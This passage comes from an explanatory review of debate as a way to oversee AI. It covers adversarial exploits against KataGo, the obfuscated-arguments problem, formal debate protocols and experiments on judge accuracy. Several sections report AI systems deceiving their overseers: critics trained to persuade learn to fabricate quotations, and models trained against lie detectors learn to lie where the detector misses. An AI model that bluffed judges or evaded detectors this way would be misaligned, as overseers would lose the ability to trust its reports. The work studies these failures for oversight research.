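| The same, to May 2024, with newer attacks added | not reported | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine-round arms race | a few percent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |
| Mixed network | 23.9%, against 70.4% for a convolutional one | not tested |

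Every defence that faced a newly trained adversary lost to it often. The mixed network's result is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against the original adversary, so, like the other successes in the first column, it is little evidence of robustness. KataGo's official training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. These are stronger than the old networks, but the vision transformer's losses give little reason to assume they are safe from ring attacks.

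Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands one variation can defend against the others about as easily, but the defended programs didn't generalize this way. Tseng and colleagues also found an entirely different exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

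The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the final program from the arms race won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist attacks that had already been found also took relatively little computing power. Finding them used 18 times as much during the arms race. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, if someone can find varied attacks more efficiently.

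### What self-play leaves unexplored

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against opponents with its own strength and habits may have little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game in 10,000. Even if the program lost every such game, learning to handle rings would raise its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Often it wouldn't lose, because its opponent is a copy that also evaluates the ring as safe and so doesn't attack it. An adversary that can create a ring in every game can use the same error to win almost every time.

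A system's strength against its own copies is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the worst-case opponent. KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Idealized forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where no such adversary could exist, but KataGo's training evidently stopped well short of one.

Self-play may not fully explain the weakness. Ju and colleagues trained their Go networks on a million games between strong humans, and the convolutional network still lost 70.4% of its games against the original adversary. Its games against the adversary began with a ring already on the board, so they tested whether the network could handle a ring, not whether the adversary could create one. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, in which case any training on ordinary play could leave the same weakness.

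Training against more varied opponents helps, but so far it hasn't been enough to prevent exploitation. In an experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained against a population of different opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a new program trained to exploit them eventually beat each one more than half the time.

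The Go results are evidence that two copies of a model can debate for a very long time without either trying a kind of argument that would defeat both. Self-play left whole classes of exploit unexplored even though Go's rules always determine the winner correctly. Debaters have the additional problem of training on the verdicts of a judge that makes mistakes.

### Persuasion remains the objective

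Sceptics also object that debate rewards the players for convincing the judge, so truth helps them only as far as the judge recognizes it. A critic trained on the judge's verdicts optimizes the same proxy as the model it criticizes. If the critic becomes more persuasive, it may be better at explaining real flaws, inventing false ones, or both, and the reward is the same either way.

The problem could get worse if honest debate succeeds in making the proposer more accurate. Suppose the critic must always argue against the proposer's answer. When half the answers are wrong, the critic has a real flaw to point out in half its debates. When 95% are right, it has one in only 5% of debates and must mislead the judge to win the rest. Most of its training debates would then reward it only for dishonesty. It might learn to fabricate quotations, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did against a weakened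 judge.

Longer debates don't remove the critic's incentive to raise false objections. The proposer can rebut them, but the judge has to decide whether each rebuttal works, and the critic can learn to make objections that are hard to rebut. Replacing the human judge with a model trained on human verdicts would again make oversight depend on a model that can be exploited.

Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues do, is one way to weaken the incentive. A critic that sees no flaw can then earn reward by saying so, if the judge also accepts the answer. But if the judge wrongly distrusts a sound answer, the critic still gains by attacking it.

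### Replies to the sceptics

Supporters can accept much of this and still prefer debate, because it only has to do better than training a proposer with no opponent. FAR.AI's table gives debate and training on a learned reward model identical ratings, so it provides no reason to choose the unopposed proposer. An exploit that fools a judge working alone may fail once a critic points it out. Debate would be the worse choice if the critic's false objections did more damage than its true ones prevented, or if developers trusted debated answers so much that they dropped other checks.

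Some errors may also be tolerable. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 for arriving, 3 for circling the block when someone has put misleading stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker can waste the passenger's time by making the car circle the block, but can't get a crash rewarded. The danger depends on how harmful the worst exploit is, so an evaluator needn't be perfect if it reliably rejects catastrophic actions.

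*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It applies only under a related condition, that causing an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. Developers can then keep training the system during deployment and correct errors before they add up. According to the paper, the condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, for which a single action might be enough. It may hold for earlier systems that do safety research under careful supervision, and their work might help make the later ones safe.

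Even where single errors are harmless, assuming they will stay rare is risky. KataGo almost never mishandled a ring of stones in ordinary play, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent that kept forming such rings.

The third reply is that an opponent can adapt, and most of the red-teaming experiments with attacks that change support it. With GPT-Red, OpenAI also found that models that faced a learning attacker improved faster than models that faced fixed ones, and ended up more robust to prompt injections they hadn't seen in training.

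The overseer can adapt too. FAR.AI suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the latest overseer. The overseer then doesn't have to resist every exploit the first time, as long as the same one doesn't keep fooling it. If the retrained system behaves differently from the original, the difference may reveal an exploit, but someone still has to recognize it. Debate with a fixed judge doesn't allow this kind of retraining against an improved overseer.

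### How often training finds the exploit

The two sides mostly agree about incentives. If a false answer can win, training rewards the model for finding it, and no experiment is needed to show that. How much error is acceptable depends on the stakes and is partly a matter of judgement. The open empirical questions are how often training finds an exploit, how the harm from an exploit compares with the effort of fixing it, whether critics mostly learn to expose errors or to bluff, and how all of this changes as models grow. FAR.AI points out that if robustness improves more slowly than general ability, the gap between them will widen.

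Lie detectors provide a fairly clean test of how often training finds an exploit, though the test involves only one trained model and no debate. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave a language model questions it could answer truthfully or with a lie. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app that recently showed unsuitable content to children. A detector trained on the model's internal activity flags likely lies. Flagged answers go to a simulated expert who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheaper simulated labeler who prefers lies. A lie scores 2 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it, while the truth scores 1.

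If the detector catches a fraction *p* of lies, a lie scores 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, on average. Lying at random therefore scores lower than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. At 99%, the average is −0.97, but the 1% of lies that go undetected still score 2. Unless the detector is perfect, a model can therefore outscore an honest one by learning to tell only the lies the detector misses.

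Whether the model learned to do this depended on the training method. When it learned by trying out its own answers, it was sometimes deceptive in over 85% of cases while evading the detector. It stayed honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. When it learned from a fixed set of answers, which leaves less room to explore, it was deceptive in under 25% of cases at realistic detection rates.

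Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. They didn't know whether undetected deception would rise or fall, since a larger model might be easier to read but also better at exploiting the detector's gaps. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This is evidence against the view that stronger models always exploit their helpers more, although 14% is far above the 1% of lies that the detector originally missed. The result also depended on training the detector on similar conversations. With a detector trained on a different dataset, catching the same share of lies could mean flagging so many truthful answers that the method became impractical.

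## Whether honest arguments can be defended at affordable cost

The sceptics' examples mostly involve flaws that nobody notices. Debate can also fail when the honest player knows that the opponent's argument is wrong but would take too long to find the mistake. The honest player then has nothing to show the judge, and the false argument stands.

### How human debates exposed the problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one, before a judge who found the question confusing. The team wanted judges to choose correctly over 90% of the time after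 reading for at most ten minutes.

Early debates had few rules, so dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. Even clever, well-motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. New rules therefore required debaters to split each argument into a few short claims. Each later round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge decided the whole debate on a single narrow point. Debaters could also question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, played by a teammate, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a vague statement later.

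These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but they treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too big for either debater to understand fully. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of work. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

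### One false step among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because logicians treat "if A then F" as true whenever A is false.

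Alice defends each of the two claims in a similar way, using a new statement that could be true or false. The two claims become four, and still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, one of them false. She doesn't know which one, because she doesn't know which of her statements are true.

Bob knows F is false, so he knows there is a bad step somewhere. But he can honestly give any particular step only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the bad one. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to check 973 steps for a 95% chance.

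The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. If Alice defended a true claim with 1,024 sound steps, a dishonest Bob could say he was sure there was a mistake but couldn't tell where, just as an honest Bob might say about a flawed argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one player who is certain of every step, and another who is very slightly less certain. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

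### Why a debater can know the answer and miss the flaw

A question about prime numbers shows how this can happen. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A fast test proves it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. Bob knows one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand rounds. RSA encryption depends on it being infeasible to factor such numbers.

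Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest player could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so Bob's failure to find one is no evidence for Alice. They saw no equally clear warning sign in the physics arguments.

An expert may answer a physics question using sophisticated concepts and a feel for similar problems. An argument that a layperson can follow may have a completely different structure from the expert's reasoning, so the expert's understanding doesn't show which branch of the argument is wrong. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but said the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify. For example, a physicist may only be able to say that one way of setting up the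 problem feels messy and another feels clean.

The evidence for the problem comes from one team working mainly on physics. Barnes said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that obfuscation helped dishonest debaters in free-form debates, where they had many other tricks.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion wrong. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first condition, while prover–estimator debate and a more recent protocol rely on the second.

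### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and to have the judge check only the step that Bob disputes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe this protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It applies the cross-examination from the circuit example to human judgment.

A hidden flaw doesn't help Alice here, because Bob can check the 1,024 steps until he finds it. The protocol assumes that both players can predict how a person would judge each step. If the original task takes T steps, the honest player needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol's name refers to this saving for both the honest player and the judge.

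The 2018 result about PSPACE put no limit on the honest player's computation. According to the 2024 version of the paper, this could allow a debate that an honest model could win only by searching through every possible solution.

The main example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so experts would have to read an entire contract to produce one training label. With a reliable Bob, they would need to read only a few sentences.

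People don't always agree about a sentence, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw is there. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

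This version requires that if every probability in the argument shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion is right only if 100 independent steps are all right. If each step's probability falls from 100% to 99%, the conclusion's falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least 63. The number of human judgments grows with K<sup>2</sup>, so this argument needs thousands of times as many as one with K = 1.

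That number is also constant only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With the figures in the 2023 protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples even when K = 1. The proof isn't designed to keep this number low, and a practical version would presumably use a much rougher estimate.

More fundamentally, Alice must be able to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impossible. During training, a model might learn a shortcut that answers a question in a few steps, while an argument for the answer that people could check might be about as long as all of the model's training text.

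Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps and each one stands for 1,000 steps that a person could check. Writing out everything would take a million steps. Alice could instead write only her own 1,000 steps and expand just the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000, but this would let her include steps that neither player knows how to evaluate. Bob could then no longer tell which step to dispute, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

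The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind she relies on. He would give her a related problem that he had constructed so that he knew the answer. In the RSA case, he could multiply two large primes himself and ask her which range contains a factor. If she couldn't say, the judge would have a reason to ignore her claims about RSA-2048. This test works only in some cases.

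### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The protocol first appeared in 2025. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
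2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until a human judge decides the last one.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game in which Alice earns reward when she correctly predicts the direction of an error. In the last round, the judge's answer determines the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his numbers for its subclaims.

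Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. If she said 90% was too high, the signs would reverse and the average would still be zero.

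Alice could gain an advantage if she knew which subclaim was false and Bob didn't. The theorem rules this out by giving Bob access to Alice's abilities, as he would have if both were copies of the same model. Irving told a reader that any result of this kind requires Bob to know what Alice knows, and that it would fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

A dishonest Bob creates a different problem. Suppose Alice defends a true claim with 100 true steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is then giving the claim a 0% chance of being true, but each step a 99% chance. Whichever step Alice picks, he is off by only one percentage point, so she can gain almost nothing by exposing him.

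The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times ε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100. By contrast, suppose a drug counts as working if most studies find that it works, and two thirds of them do. To deny that the drug works, Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about at least one of the studies that found it works, so ρ = 4. Alice can earn a substantial reward by pointing to that study.

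If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because Bob can still, on average, beat unstable false arguments. The original proof mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability.

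### What the Stackelberg guarantee requires

The main guarantee is that at any Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response.

The theorem's conditions are strict. Alice must be able to solve every subproblem on all but a fraction ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of questions, where *d* is the number of rounds, and her arguments must be stable on all but the same fraction. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees at least 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on no more than about two questions in a million. Alice might still do well if the conditions fail more often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

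Bob also needs a lot of computation, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The proof's bound on his computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it. It builds the strategy by gradually correcting any errors that Alice could detect, and each correction requires the true answers. Training would have to find a similar strategy using only the debate's rewards. The strategy also has to suit the particular Alice that Bob faces. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so the judge may still get some of them wrong.

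### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that introduced the protocol. But she thought it should change few people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the paper's title a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account of the problem.

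She argued that a judge could already reject obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was still accepting honest arguments that look the same. In the language of proofs, the judge could have soundness but not completeness. The stability condition excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right, so it doesn't provide completeness for them.

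Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. Obfuscation might be rare, either because the recipe fails for most real claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would notice any flaw in it. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a lemma about primality is right, even in a long proof, but can't tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

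Irving agreed with her and said later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. He said his team wanted more debates with people and more datasets designed to produce obfuscated arguments. According to the post, the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who was discussing future experiments with Irving, gave the result more weight. He argued that most people who knew of the problem should change their views of it significantly, because it now threatens only completeness.

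That is an improvement for a developer who mainly fears rewarding false answers. It helps less when the developer needs the system to do useful work, because Alice gets little reward for a correct answer that she can't defend in a stable way. She might then learn to give a less accurate answer that is easier to defend.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim for the next round or shows that her conclusion depends too much on a few of them, in which case she loses at once. A human judge decides the final subclaim.

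Suppose the players agree that a modelling assumption is justified if most of the relevant papers are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the majority claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers, all of them among the two thirds she listed as supportive. Bob doesn't need to know which ones she misreported, because if he picks one of the listed papers at random, he catches a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

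With 99 papers, the calculation depends on how many Alice claims:

| Papers Alice lists as supportive | Fewest she must have misreported if the majority claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

If Alice lists 50 papers, a single misreported one reverses the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers, so she loses immediately with 50, even if all of them support her.

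The last column gives the *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the theory of computation that Li and colleagues write as ρ. Bob weights the subclaims so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that allows this. When Alice lists 66 papers, at least 17 have to be wrong to reverse her conclusion, so Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks subclaims with probability proportional to weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

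This is the same quantity as the stability number in prover–estimator debate, but here Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers. He no longer has to estimate how likely each paper is to be sound.

### What the search costs

In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a lie to one of the subclaims that support it. After *d* rounds, the chance that a false subclaim reaches the judge, or that Alice has already lost, is at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>. Running the debate on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question, makes it very likely that at least one run catches her. Checking everything would take *q*<sup>d</sup> judgments if each claim splits into *q* subclaims.

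With 99 subclaims, a sensitivity (ρ) of 4 and three rounds (d), there are 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, final claims. One debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, or 1/64. Running 191 debates raises the chance of catching it at least once above 95%, and requires at most 191 human judgments, far fewer than checking every final claim. But the number of debates needed still rises exponentially with the number of rounds. With ten rounds, ρ<sup>d</sup> is about a million.

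Debate saves the judge no work on the 1,024-step argument. Alice built it by splitting each claim into two subclaims that both had to be true, so *q* = 2 and ρ = 2. Each split looks harmless, and a limit of 4 would allow it. But after ten rounds, Bob follows the lie all the way to the judge in only one debate in 1,024, so the judge might as well read every step.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, whereas in prover–estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. An honest Alice who can find a suitable argument and solve its subproblems wins against any Bob. If her answer is false, Bob wins with high probability over repeated debates by following the fixed sampling rule. This holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect training to reach a dominant strategy more easily, but report no training experiment.

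They also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. If every split in the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then any method that learns about human judgment only by asking questions needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. If a method asks fewer, there must be a set of final claims that it is unlikely to ask about, but where different human judgments would reverse the correct answer. If those judgments did change, the method would usually get the same replies and so give the same answer as before.

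Doubly-efficient debate may not break this limit, even though its judge checks only one step. The limit also counts the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting human judgment, and in this protocol he may have to go through the whole argument.

To beat the limit, a protocol would have to use something other than questions and answers. Classic results about proofs do this by examining the code of the program being checked, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment. They suggest instead looking for ways to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol largely ignores.

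### Whether robust arguments need an opponent

The judge may not need Bob if a robust argument, when wrong, contains so many flaws that random checks will find one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able players, at least one of whom is truthful. They show that one untrusted prover can be enough if changing any small fraction ε of the human judgments would not change the answer. In their most efficient version, the number of human judgments grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the guarantee holds against provers with limited computing power.

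They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every human judgment being right, a judge with only one prover has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle this case with a single check, because Bob searches for the error. An opponent therefore helps most with fragile arguments that are short enough to write out in full. Even for robust arguments, Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice break down her claim as the debate proceeds.

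### Assumptions about people and research

All these results treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question. In the simplest versions, its answers are always right. The version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgments allows people to disagree, but it still uses the share who agree as the standard. If 90% of people share a mistake, Alice can win by predicting that 90% will make it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions.

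Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but a majority vote doesn't correct errors that most people share. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable. Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if people judged every branch of the argument. He was particularly concerned about plans to use these methods for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

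The theorems also assume that everyone starts with a correct rule for combining the subclaims. In the example with 99 papers, Bob can catch Alice if she misreports a paper. But if 66 papers support the claim and all rely on the same faulty dataset, he can't object unless the judge can recognize the fault in each paper. Alice has honestly reported a stable argument for a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it, but they acknowledge that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

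A review of many trials may easily meet the stability condition, but a mathematical proof usually doesn't, because one false lemma can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check. Much research falls between the two. An experiment may have plenty of supporting evidence but still depend on one instrument working properly, and a program may pass hundreds of tests but fail because of one line that none of them covers. Researchers can sometimes make such work more stable by adding a second instrument or more tests, but the work itself then takes more resources.

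Nobody has measured how often the claims that matter in research have stable arguments. Pfau proposed a small test in which debaters who can see a textbook's proof argue about whether the proof uses a certain theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof was more natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

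## Whether hearing a critic makes a weak judge more accurate

The guarantees for debate protocols assume very capable players. Researchers have also run debates with ordinary people and off-the-shelf language models to test whether a judge who hears both sides picks the right answer more often than one who doesn't. The players in these experiments argue as instructed, without being trained to win, and the experimenters use an answer key to count the judge's mistakes.

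### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about long articles and stories. Giving the text to the debaters but not the judge was an easy way to make the debaters better informed. Parrish and colleagues tried this in 2022 with people as both debaters and judges. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), neither the one-turn nor the two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

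Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using skilled human debaters who could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one side. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit disappeared. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues restored the benefit by making the model debaters more persuasive, partly through best-of-N selection by a model judge. They tested this with both human and model judges.

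| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Hidden from the judge | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Full text | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Story, except quotations | 84%, against 74% with one advocate |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | Story, except quotations | 88%, against 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | Story, except quotations | 76%, against 48% with no help |
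| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models, three of them weaker | An article, in three tasks out of nine | Clear gain over no help only where there was an article |

A debate can make a judge more accurate without making it any better at evaluating arguments, because a debater can quote the sentence that settles the question. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that this accounts for most of the gain. In the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than with no help, but every judge did better still when it could read the article.

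The other six tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic. Nothing was hidden from the judge, whose only disadvantage was that it was usually a weaker model. On the five text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest judge (Gemma 7B) and the strongest (Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself) less accurate than when they answered alone. Debate also made no significant difference on the sixth task, which used images.

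More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This is encouraging because debaters can be made more persuasive without anyone knowing the right answers. But the effect was smaller in the 2024 experiments on nine tasks than in Khan and colleagues' work on QuALITY, and it was weakest where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised the debaters' win rate without noticeably improving the judge's accuracy.

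### Consultancy as a baseline

Many of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right only half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Two debaters can't mislead a trusting judge this way, because they contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the judges' errors in the experiments with people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate beat consultancy on every task in the 2024 experiments, but Kenton and colleagues warned that the even split between right and wrong answers probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

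*Open consultancy* is a fairer comparison, because the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. If it is right on 75 of 100 questions, a judge who always believes it will be 75% accurate despite approving all 25 wrong answers. A model trained on these verdicts would earn the same reward whatever it said.

The judges in the 2024 experiments found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second model had to argue against the consultant's choice, the judges were slightly less accurate if the consultant was right and much more accurate if it was wrong. That is probably a good tradeoff for training.

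*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that existing debate experiments don't generalize to other ways of overseeing AI. It proposes measuring how strongly each method favours truth-telling over deception, which would allow debate to be compared directly with other methods.

### Five pairs of models with nothing hidden

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks in which the judge can see everything, using much stronger models and open consultancy as the baseline. The proposer writes an answer and argues for it. A copy of the same model acts as critic and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the answer is correct.

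There were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every square is right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that agrees with everything. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate but has caught no errors. F1 is calculated separately for the correct and the incorrect answers:

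F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the F1 score for incorrect answers, TP is the number of incorrect answers the judge rejects, FP is the number of correct answers it rejects, and FN is the number of incorrect answers it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.82 for the correct answers and 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the 70 correct answers and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones gets 0.88 for the correct answers and 0.70 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.79.

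The table shows debate's improvement over open consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem to check the answer.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
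| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The size of the first gain depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, it fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

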